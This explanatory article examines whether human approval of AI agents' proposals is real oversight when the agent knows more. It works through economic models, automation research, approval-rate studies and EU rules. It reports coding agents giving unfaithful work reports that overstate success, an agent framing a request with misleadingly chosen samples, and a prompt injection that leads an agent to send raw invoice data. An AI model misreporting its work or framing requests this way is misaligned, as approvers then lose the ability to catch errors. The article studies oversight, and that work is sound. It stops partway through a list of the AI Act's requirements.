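# Information asymmetry between human overseers and AI systems

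## What approval means when the AI knows more than the approver

Information asymmetry occurs when one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other does not. Economists have long studied it between patients and doctors, insurers and customers, and shareholders and managers. It now also arises between people and AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out long tasks by reading files, running programs and sending messages. A common safeguard is an approver, a person who must consent before an agent's proposal or action goes ahead. Approvers are one kind of overseer, a term for anyone responsible for noticing and correcting what an AI system does wrong. An agent has often processed far more material before requesting consent than the approver will ever read, and researchers disagree about whether consent given under these conditions amounts to oversight.

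### One request and four gaps

Suppose a wholesaler's finance manager asks an agent to clean up the company's supplier records. The agent goes through six thousand invoices, contracts and emails, then asks the manager to approve merging 140 pairs of accounts that look like duplicates. The manager sees one paragraph with the number of merges, the matching method, three sample pairs and an assurance that the agent checked every pair against tax numbers. One pair is really two companies with similar names in the same building, and after the merge one will receive the other's payments.

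The proof that they are separate is in an email from 2023, which the agent processed and the manager has never opened. This is a gap in access. There is also a gap in comprehension, because the paragraph gives the matching method as "similarity above 0.85" and she cannot tell whether 0.85 is strict or lax. The third gap is in attention. She has dealt with many of these suppliers for years and could judge the pairs well enough, but at two minutes a pair the list would take her nearly five hours, and other requests are waiting. The agent also framed the request by picking three samples that are all obvious misspellings of a single name. If she had seen one doubtful pair, she might have asked for the emails or spent the five hours checking the list.

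Closing one gap can widen another. If the company gave the manager all six thousand files, she would have time to read almost none of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists three conditions for successful monitoring that roughly match access, attention and comprehension: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Comprehension tends to get the least notice, perhaps because a dashboard seems to solve the problem. United Nations University's essay on corporate governance, *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?*, illustrates this with a data scientist, a board member and a regulator who draw very different conclusions from the same dashboard.

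*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, gives figures that bear on how much attention users pay to what they approve. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which request consent to one specific action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. As Anthropic concedes, most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The company was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The difference between the two rates is stronger evidence that users review prompts carelessly, though plans may also contain more to object to.

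An experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, resembles the finance manager's situation. In their leading example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file is forbidden because its contents were copied from the raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

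Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and gave each person twelve requests, half of them unsafe. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when the screen showed a short description of the action, 43.3% when it showed exact details, and 32.5% when it showed the user's original instruction and a full log of events. The fourth version combined the same facts as the log into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the supporting events, and people who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

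Access to the facts therefore matters a good deal, but it is not enough, since people with every fact on the screen still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. The benefit of organising the facts better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The better screens also slowed people down. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 to 39 seconds with the two fullest screens, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Hossain and colleagues excluded any framing by the agent by drawing their screens only from a trusted record of events, whereas the finance manager has only the agent's account.

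### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists distinguish two kinds of information asymmetry by what the less informed party doesn't know. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave the classic statement, calling the one who delegates the "principal" and the one who acts the "agent". With hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may watch the action and still not know whether it was the right one. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent did, and cannot work it out from the result because chance affects the result too. Arrow's example is a patient who cannot check whether the physician was as diligent as possible. Later writers often call the two problems adverse selection and moral hazard, insurance terms that Arrow thought fitted only special cases. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent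 Problems* (2026) and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) apply both concepts to AI.

In the supplier case, the 2023 email is hidden information, and whether the agent checked all 140 pairs against tax numbers is hidden action.

Hidden information can defeat an approver who reasons perfectly well. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login system, and on inspecting the code it has found a fault that the rewrite would expose. The executive cannot inspect the code. In Tong's numbers a sound rewrite is worth 430 to her, a faulty one costs her 840, and she puts the chance of a fault at 30%. Her expected gain from letting it go ahead is

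0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,

which beats the zero she gets by stopping it. She would step in only if she put the chance of a fault above about 34%. The agent in this model wants exactly what she wants. Asking for review has a cost, however, and an agent that expects her to wave the proposal through has no reason to pay it, so the faulty rewrite happens. The harm disappears if the two sides can treat a request for review as a credible sign of trouble.

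Hidden action is a problem with AI agents too. Arrow's typical example is effort, which people have reasons to spare themselves, such as a physician's wish to go home. AI agents have no obvious counterpart to those reasons, but their reports still sometimes misstate what they did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared a sample of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of the work. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected, 69.3% overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The new code discarded every instruction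 it received, and the user found out only after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

An agent can make an unsupported claim without intending to deceive, and the claim may still be true. The figures for coding agents do not transfer directly to supplier records, but they give the finance manager a reason to distrust the sentence about tax numbers, which is the one most likely to reassure her. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about delegated work, describes a similar case in which an agent reported a job as done and the user later discovered that one of 15 files had never changed.

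### What approval is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for the person involved, including correction, accountability and friction. An approver's most important jobs are to catch errors, discourage bad proposals and establish who is responsible.

People usually think of approval as a way to catch errors, and all four gaps directly affect that function. Approval can also discourage errors before they happen. A clerk who expects the manager to read the list will prepare it more carefully, even if the manager doesn't read it that day. It is doubtful how far this carries over to an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article that applies the theory of agency to AI, argues that financial rewards might not change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and that it is unclear how anyone could impose penalties or social sanctions on one.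 Developers can also influence later models by training them on people's approvals and refusals. Careless approvals would then shape those models too, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight.

Approval can assign responsibility even when the approver has scrutinised nothing. A manager who approves a list leaves the same entry in the system whether she spent five hours on it or five seconds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent that froze customers' accounts with the approval of a reviewer who handled three hundred proposals a day, or about one every minute and a half over an eight-hour day. The book calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person whose role is to take the blame for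 a system's failures without the authority or information to prevent them. In the book's reading of European data protection law, the organisation remains accountable whatever the reviewer clicks, though no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation and the reviewer.

Blame inside an organisation may fall on someone else. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older technological disasters, gives an example in which a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug and a nurse is blamed for not catching it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, describes a case similar to the supplier one. It recommends that agents prepare invoice validation while the finance department remains responsible for booking and payment, and it warns that a badly designed version of this arrangement leaves the human "formally responsible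 but practically powerless".

### Where people approve AI output now

Software development has gone furthest in having people approve AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company where AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approvals without comment roughly doubled. But reversals of earlier changes grew 1.4 times per developer while changes overall grew 1.8 times, and some of the checking had moved to automated review, so the rise in silent approvals doesn't establish that more bad code got through. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that across open-source AI projects, changes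 with traces of AI authorship got human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts produced it.

In medicine, Gaube and colleagues describe radiologists and emergency clinicians who review an AI tool's flags for bleeding on head scans and decide on treatment under time pressure. Government agencies also use people to check AI output, but an information technology official at the US Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. A reviewer's presence can also have legal effects that have little to do with catching mistakes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that some European data protection rights apply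 only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a system with a nominal human in it may fall outside them. Company boards face the problem less directly, when they rely on AI-driven reports on the business. The United Nations University essay describes executives without technical training as having formal power but depending in practice on systems they do not fully understand.

### Four views of the problem

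One view is that approval becomes a formality when the AI knows more than the approver. The approver keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but real authority passes to whoever has the information. Mitchell and colleagues argue a strong version of this view, that prolonged use of AI wears down the skills oversight needs. Others hold that an approver can oversee a better-informed party, as directors oversee managers, by asking questions, testing answers and being willing to refuse. A third view is that developers should build the AI to disclose whatever it knows that bears on the decision. A fourth is that people should set limits on what an agent may do instead of approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leans this way. It says that approving every action becomes impossible as agents' tasks grow longer, and calls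 for human decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk and reversibility.

Much of the dispute is about whether approvers notice errors in proposals. The charge that approval is a formality is much weaker if they usually do, but if they seldom do, better summaries may only make people more comfortable. The hopeful views also depend on the better-informed party telling approvers what matters, including what counts against its own proposal. Another question is whether legal duties designed around human managers carry over to AI. Directors' duty of care under company law includes informing themselves before they approve managers' work, but the law developed around managers whom a court can question and a company can dismiss.

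## The case that approval becomes a formality

An approver can lose control of decisions even when she does her job and nobody lies to her. Aghion and Tirole showed how in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), an economic model of companies that also fits the approval of AI proposals. They distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. They observe that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions below them. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she refrains when he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

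### How real authority passes to the subordinate

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out at most one of several projects, which at first all look the same to both of them. Each then investigates. The superior learns exactly what every project would bring with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e. Both choose how hard to try, and each further increase in the probability of learning takes more effort than the last. The subordinate then tells the superior as much as he likes, and she picks a project or does nothing.

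The superior's and subordinate's aims overlap only in part. The superior would earn B from her own favourite project and αB on average from the subordinate's favourite, where α, the "congruence parameter", is above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both favour the same project.

If the superior has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and his proposal makes no difference. If only the subordinate has learned them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. This isn't carelessness. At least one project would do her serious harm and she can't tell which, so choosing for herself is dangerous. Doing nothing earns zero, while his proposal earns αB on average. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

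E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

Suppose the subordinate is an AI that is informed about 90% of cases, while the approver informs herself about 20%. She decides those 20%. The AI decides 90% of the other 80%, which is 72% of all cases, and the remaining 8% stay undecided. Out of every hundred cases, she signs 92 decisions but makes only 20 of them herself. If α is 0.9, the AI's choice differs from the one she would have made in about 7 of its 72 decisions.

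She still benefits from the arrangement. Her expected payoff is 0.2B + 0.648B, or about 0.85B, more than four times what she would get from her own investigations alone. If α were only 0.5, her payoff would drop to 0.56B, but she would sign the same number of decisions.

A better-informed AI also gives the approver less reason to inform herself. Her knowledge helps only when the AI would have proposed nothing, or something she likes less, so the value of extra knowledge is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, this expression equals 0.55B when the AI is informed 50% of the time, 0.19B at 90% and 0.11B at 99%.

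Aghion and Tirole describe other conditions that give subordinates more real authority. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each. If a project loses value while she investigates, she investigates more briefly, and if α is high enough she doesn't investigate at all. Their example is company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives, and who usually have to accept it as it stands. Sharing the job among several superiors may not help, because each has a reason to leave the investigating to the others. The reviewer described above, who had three hundred loan proposals a day, was short of both time and attention.

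A person who approves an AI's work may control even less than Aghion and Tirole's model implies. In the model, a superior who has informed herself can choose any of the projects. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who reviews an AI's shortlist and a procurement director who sees suppliers in an order that an AI chose. The recruiter could study every name on the shortlist and never learn about a better candidate whom the AI left out.

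In a company, the superior's loss of control has a benefit, because subordinates investigate harder when they expect to get their way. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company does best to overload its managers somewhat, so that they can't interfere too much. It is hard to see why an AI agent would investigate harder for this reason, and the person overseeing it may become less motivated. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, an article on research by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, warns that people may search less hard for alternatives when an AI has too much authority. In a law article on AI agents, Kolt (2026) also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

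### When checking stops paying

Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of investigation abstract, but a rough calculation in money leads to the same place. Reviewing a proposal pays only if

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of review.

Suppose a bad proposal would cost the company $100,000, a review catches half of the bad ones, and each review takes $50 of someone's time. If 1% of proposals are bad, a review saves $500 on average, well above its cost. At 0.1% it saves $50, exactly what it costs, and below that it loses money. At 0.05%, five out of ten thousand proposals are bad, and together they cost $500,000. Reviewing all ten thousand would also cost $500,000 and would prevent only half of the damage. A company that skips the reviews is acting sensibly, and if it keeps an approver anyway, her signature is a formality.

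The break-even error rate equals the cost of review divided by the product of the detection rate and the loss from an error. If a mistake would cost $10 million, review is worth its cost until errors fall below one in 100,000. Cheaper review also lowers the break-even rate. But people may notice a smaller share of errors as errors become rare. If detection fell from 50% to 10%, review would stop being worth its cost once errors fell below 0.5%, instead of 0.1%. The view is therefore strongest for large numbers of moderately important decisions and weakest for a few very dangerous ones.

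So far the approver has weighed the company's whole loss, but her own loss is usually smaller. If a missed error would cost her the equivalent of $5,000 in bonus and reputation, and she bears all $50 of the effort, checking is worth it to her only when the error rate is above 2%. Between 0.1% and 2%, the company wants her to check, but she has no selfish reason to.

She also has to guess the error rate, and a long run of good proposals may lead her to guess too low. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats workers' misperception of what an AI can do as affecting how much effort they make, and so whether a better AI improves the joint result. Effort may also drop suddenly. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a rational worker who decides what to delegate and how thoroughly to verify it, and they find "phase transitions", points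 at which tiny differences produce a different way of working.

People fit this picture only partly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, as the calculation implies. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Moehring's research with radiologists had similar results. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the AI alone did better than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those who used it did no better on average than those who didn't. People who underrate an AI don't simply approve whatever it gives them. But that doesn't make their approval useful, since overruling good advice is no more helpful than accepting bad advice. The best policy that Agarwal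 and colleagues found was to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer could try to close the gap between the company's interest and the approver's by paying for good results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, and called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate this result and prove a more general one.

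The employer in this setting can't see how much effort the checker makes, only whether the final output is correct. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a checker who makes the effort corrects a wrong answer with probability q. If the checker earns R for each correct output, making the effort raises her expected pay by p × q × R, since effort changes nothing when the AI was already right. As p shrinks, R has to grow in proportion to 1/p to keep her checking. Nearly all outputs are then correct even without checking, so the employer pays this growing reward on nearly every task.

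With the earlier figures of $50 for a review and 50% detection, R must be at least $100 divided by p:

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | What one review saves the company | Reward per correct output needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $500 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $50 | $100,000 |

At a 1% error rate, the company would have to pay the reviewer about $10,000 a task for a review that costs her $50 of effort and saves the company $500. If this reward is her only pay, hiring her stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 4.4%, although the review itself remains worthwhile until the rate falls to 0.1%.

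More elaborate bonus schemes don't stop the necessary pay from rising without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. Yin and colleagues show this for any scheme that depends only on accuracy, including random spot checks, rewards for a high overall score and comparisons with other workers. Their lower bound for these schemes grows much more slowly, however, with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral worker. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.01% multiplies 1/p by a hundred but only doubles its logarithm. A well-designed scheme might therefore remain affordable even when errors are quite rare, although a lower bound doesn't establish that such a scheme exists.

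Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, which an AI partly wrote, lists three things a rational company may do instead: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The summary also warns of companies that require a human in the loop without rethinking pay and responsibility, and so only appear to have control. This is the formality that this view predicts, and it is probably the cheapest outcome for a company that has to show a regulator or a customer that somebody approved.

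In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes the same tension in hiring. Firms want managers to use an algorithm's recommendations but stay alert enough to override them, and better recommendations give managers less reason to stay alert.

The paradox has a fairly simple solution in theory. Yin and colleagues propose planting some tasks on which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong, and paying the checker a bonus only when she corrects one of them. Her incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how many the AI makes. If 2% of tasks contain a planted error and she catches half of them, a bonus of $5,000 makes the $50 effort worthwhile. The employer pays the bonus on 1% of tasks, an average of $50 a task, however good the AI becomes.

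This greatly weakens the contracting argument, at least for the kind of work Yin and colleagues have in mind, such as labelling data. But someone must know the right answer to a planted task in advance, and the planted errors must look like the AI's own. The finance manager's company could easily slip a few pairs of plainly separate suppliers into the list of duplicates. Planting a realistic fault in a proposal to rewrite a login system would be much harder, and an approver who catches crude errors may still miss the subtle ones that matter. Planted errors also don't change the earlier calculation, since the review is still worth less than $50 when real errors are rarer than 0.1%.

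### Losing the ability to check

In the argument so far, the approver's skill is fixed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation wears it down. She wrote mainly about operators in chemical plants and similar industries, who watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He also takes over at a bad time, since something unusual has probably gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern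 that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Some came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When an agent interrupts an approver with a request after hours of work she hasn't followed, she has had no similar time to learn the state of that work.

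Bainbridge cited research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings didn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Her deepest objection was that even an operator who never tired would face an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. He can't follow them in detail as they happen, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check them.

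Bainbridge somewhat overstated the case here, at least as it applies to approvers, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The finance manager couldn't read six thousand files, but she could confirm from one email that two suppliers are separate. Bainbridge's point about unused skills is harder to rebut. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. The essay suggests that the lawyer eventually loses the ability to sense when a clause is missing.

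*The Institutional Window* (2026), an economic model of how workers' skills decline, puts a formula to the problem. Suppose a worker gains skill φ from each case that she works on herself and in which the AI fails, and loses skill γ on each case she leaves to the AI. If the AI fails in a share π of cases, her skill holds steady only if the share she works on herself is at least

γ / (φπ + γ).

If she learns ten times as much from one instructive failure as she loses by delegating one case, she must work on half of all cases herself when the AI fails in 10% of them, and on 91% when it fails in 1%. For radiology, where AI is already very good, the model gives a figure above nine cases in ten, which would leave a hospital with little benefit from the AI.

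These figures hold only if she learns nothing from checking a correct answer. *The Institutional Window* relaxes this assumption and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless she learns exactly as much from a correct answer as from a failure. That is true, but the rise can be much smaller. If she learns half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the required share in the same example rises only from about 15% to 17%. The argument from lost skill therefore depends largely on how much people learn by checking good work, which a company can influence, for instance by having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

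The other obvious remedy is for people to practice without the AI, as pilots do when they regularly fly without the autopilot. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in every shift, or simulators where that was impractical. She rejected the idea of artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry some of the same risk, though an employer can tell checkers about them and remove them before anyone acts on the output. Companies that automated to save money will be reluctant to pay for training, but Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on it.

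### What the approver can know about congruence

How much this matters depends largely on α. If an AI wants what the approver wants and knows what it is doing, she loses little when real authority passes to it, and may welcome the time saved. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, though they mention that a superior might raise it through recruitment, training, career paths or rules about what subordinates may do. The superior in their model knows the value of α, but someone approving an AI's proposals has to estimate it.

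Her best evidence is the record of cases in which she knew enough to compare the AI's choice with her own. In the earlier example, she and the AI are both informed in only 18% of cases. The record must also be very long to justify not checking. Suppose she wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.1%, the level below which review costs more than it saves. Because she catches only half of the errors, she would need about six thousand consecutive reviews without finding one, which would cost $300,000 at $50 each. A large company could afford this and share the result among all its approvers. But the result would apply only to the same version of the AI doing the same kind of work, and it would be weak evidence about rare proposals with unusually high stakes.

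Similar aims are not enough to prevent mistakes. Tong's coding agent had the same goal as the chief executive, and the faulty rewrite still went ahead.

The model also depends on the subordinate admitting when he knows nothing. He does so because some projects would hurt him too, and a guess might pick one of them. An AI agent has no such stake in the outcome, and the misleading work reports that Yang and colleagues collected suggest that it can't be relied on to admit ignorance. The 8 cases in a hundred that should have stayed undecided could then reach the approver as confident proposals. She would face 80 proposals that she can't judge, 72 well founded and 8 guesses. Accepting all 80 is still her best policy unless a guess does her, on average, more than nine times as much harm as a well-founded proposal does good. A perfectly rational approver would therefore keep approving them all,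 and occasionally one would be terrible.

Aghion and Tirole show why a human subordinate may not help his superior learn more. If she becomes informed, she chooses her own favourite project, which is worth to him only a fraction β of his favourite. If she stays ignorant, he gets his favourite, provided that he has informed himself, which happens with probability e. He gains by helping her only if β is greater than e, so the more likely he is to be informed, the less he gains. In the example, where e is 90%, her favourite would have to be worth more than 90% as much to him as his own. An AI agent may have no private interests of this sort. But if training has given it a tendency to get its proposals accepted, the same reasoning applies, and the approver would have trouble telling from the proposals alone whether it has that tendency.

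The conclusion that her authority is empty also assumes that accepting the subordinate's proposal never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. One of the projects he might propose could instead lose her money, and he might be able to prove which one. In that case, a superior who knows nothing can refuse every proposal until he proves that it isn't the harmful one. She still accepts the others without examining them, but she has used her veto to get information.

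## The case that an approver can oversee while knowing less

Some people think an approver can provide real oversight even though the AI will usually know more than she does. In their view, she only needs enough information to refuse the proposals she ought to refuse. Company directors, who supervise better-informed managers, are the usual example.

Tong's chief executive, who can't read code, shows how little information may be enough. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposed rewrite is faulty, and letting it go ahead gains her 49 on average. If she always knew whether there was a fault, she would approve only sound rewrites and gain 0.7 × 430 = 301. Now suppose an outside contractor runs a test that raises an alarm for 80% of faulty rewrites and, wrongly, for 10% of sound ones. If she refuses whenever there is an alarm, she can expect

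0.7 × 0.9 × 430 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 840 = 220.5.

One imperfect yes-or-no answer gives her 68% of the benefit of full knowledge, and she still understands nothing about the code.

The alarm helps her because she was already close to refusing. It should change her mind even if it is only 1.2 times as likely for a faulty rewrite as for a sound one. A more reliable agent would require a much better alarm. If only 1% of rewrites were faulty, she should ignore any alarm that was less than about 51 times as likely for a faulty rewrite as for a sound one. The contractor's alarm is only eight times as likely, so it would be useless to her. An approver can oversee a very reliable AI while knowing far less than it does, but she needs very precise warnings.

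### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. When an answer is easier to check than to find, an approver can judge work that she couldn't have done.

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case. An AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a small program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The approver can ignore the proof itself, which may run to a hundred thousand lines and use ideas she has never seen. She still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions carefully, because the AI may have proved something slightly different from what she wanted.

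Testing a computer program gives a weaker guarantee. If a program passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from real use, the approver can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. She learns little about rare faults, such as one that appears only on 29 February. Passing is also much weaker evidence if the AI wrote the tests.

Now suppose an AI recommends that a furniture maker close two factories and expand into Brazil. Nobody can try this a thousand times. The results will take years to appear and will depend on exchange rates and competitors as well as on the quality of the advice, and nobody will find out how another plan would have turned out. The approver can check the tariffs, rents and arithmetic. Even if these are all correct, the plan may still be bad because the AI left out a risk or a better option.

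Unlike the strategy, a proof has a standard of correctness that everyone accepts in advance and can be checked before the approver decides, without relying on the AI's word. Sometimes she can make a proposal easier to check by changing what she approves. For example, she could agree only to a trial in one Brazilian city, with the sales forecast written down beforehand, and decide about the factories later.

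A claim that something exists is also often easier to check than a claim that it doesn't. Anyone can check a proposed route of under 1,000 kilometres through forty cities by adding up the distances, but there may be no quick way to confirm that no such route exists. Similarly, one email can prove that two suppliers listed as duplicates are separate companies, but no single document can prove that all 140 pairs are duplicates. Approvers mostly face claims that nothing is wrong, which are the harder kind to check. The argument that checking is easy therefore works best once somebody has pointed to a possible error, and the AI is often best placed to do that.

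### Forcing disclosure by assuming the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a sceptical buyer can get a better-informed seller to reveal what he knows. Their reasoning also applies to an approver and an agent. Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5. The agent knows the quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but it can't fake a proof. It tries to get the approver to think as highly of the proposal as possible, perhaps because she gives bigger budgets to proposals she rates higher.

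If agents never proved anything, she would estimate every proposal at 3, the average. Agents with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by proving it. Once they do, silence is a worse sign than before, and the next agents have a reason to speak:

| Qualities for which agents stay silent | Her estimate of a silent proposal | Qualities that now gain from proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
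| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The approver ends up knowing the quality of every proposal without investigating any of them. If she treats silence as a sign of quality 1 from the start, she knows this after one step.

An approver usually just says yes or no, so she doesn't need to know exactly how good a proposal is. Suppose proposals are rated from 1 to 5 and each is worth its quality minus 2.5, so that she should approve a 3, 4 or 5 and refuse a 1 or 2. If she refuses everything that comes without proof, an agent has to prove only that its proposal is at least a 3, and she can decide correctly without finding out which proposals are 5s.

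But a yes-or-no decision also allows a second stable outcome. If she habitually approves proposals without proof, no agent has a reason to prove anything. She still gains on average, because the average proposal is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to her. Insisting on proof would give her 0.9 per proposal, but she has to start refusing before agents start proving, and nothing prompts her to do so. An AI agent also may not respond to her refusals as a seller would, unless its developers train it on them or its instructions include her requirements. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's footnote uses her veto in the same way.

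The argument can fail when she doesn't know whether the agent has any evidence, a problem that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose agents have proof only half of the time. Those who can prove a 3, 4 or 5 do so, while those who could prove a 1 or 2 stay silent, and she can't distinguish them from agents with no proof. Proposals from silent agents then have an average quality of about 2.57. That is above 2.5, so her best policy is to approve them all, including the bad ones. If agents had proof 90% of the time, she should again refuse proposals from silent agents, but she would also turn down good proposals from agents that had no proof.

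The finance manager is in this position because she doesn't know that the 2023 email exists. She could ask the agent whether any document suggests that a pair of suppliers is separate. If it says it found none, she can't tell whether there is no such document, the agent didn't look, or it missed one. A log of the files it opened would help her narrow this down. Full disclosure might not help her because, unlike the approver in the model, she can't take in everything she receives.

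The argument fails more completely when the agent can make claims but can't prove them, because a bad proposal can then come with the same assurances as a good one. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information still reaches the approver. In a simple version of their model, the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the agent knows the figure. The approver wants to grant exactly that amount, but the agent wants her to grant $10,000 more.

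The approver can't take the agent's figures at face value, because if she did, the agent would add $10,000 to each of them. At most, the agent can credibly tell her whether the right budget is below or above $30,000. She then grants the middle of that range, either $15,000 or $65,000. If the right budget is exactly $30,000, the agent would like $40,000, which is $25,000 away from both grants, so it has no preference between them. Below $30,000 it prefers the smaller grant and above $30,000 the larger one, so it has no reason to mislead her about the range. From a request for $62,400, she learns only that the right budget is above $30,000.

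The closer their aims, the more the agent can convey. If it wants $5,000 too much, it can distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about $13,000 and $47,000. If it wants $25,000 or more too much, its messages carry no information. The ranges are narrower at the bottom, so she learns more when the agent asks for less. But Crawford and Sobel's approver, like Aghion and Tirole's superior, knows exactly how far the other side's aims differ from hers. A real approver can rely on what an AI discloses only as far as she can check it, unless she has good reason to think that the AI's aims are close to her own.

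### What regulators expect of overseers

European lawmakers have also assumed that people can oversee systems that know more than they do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to:

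- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
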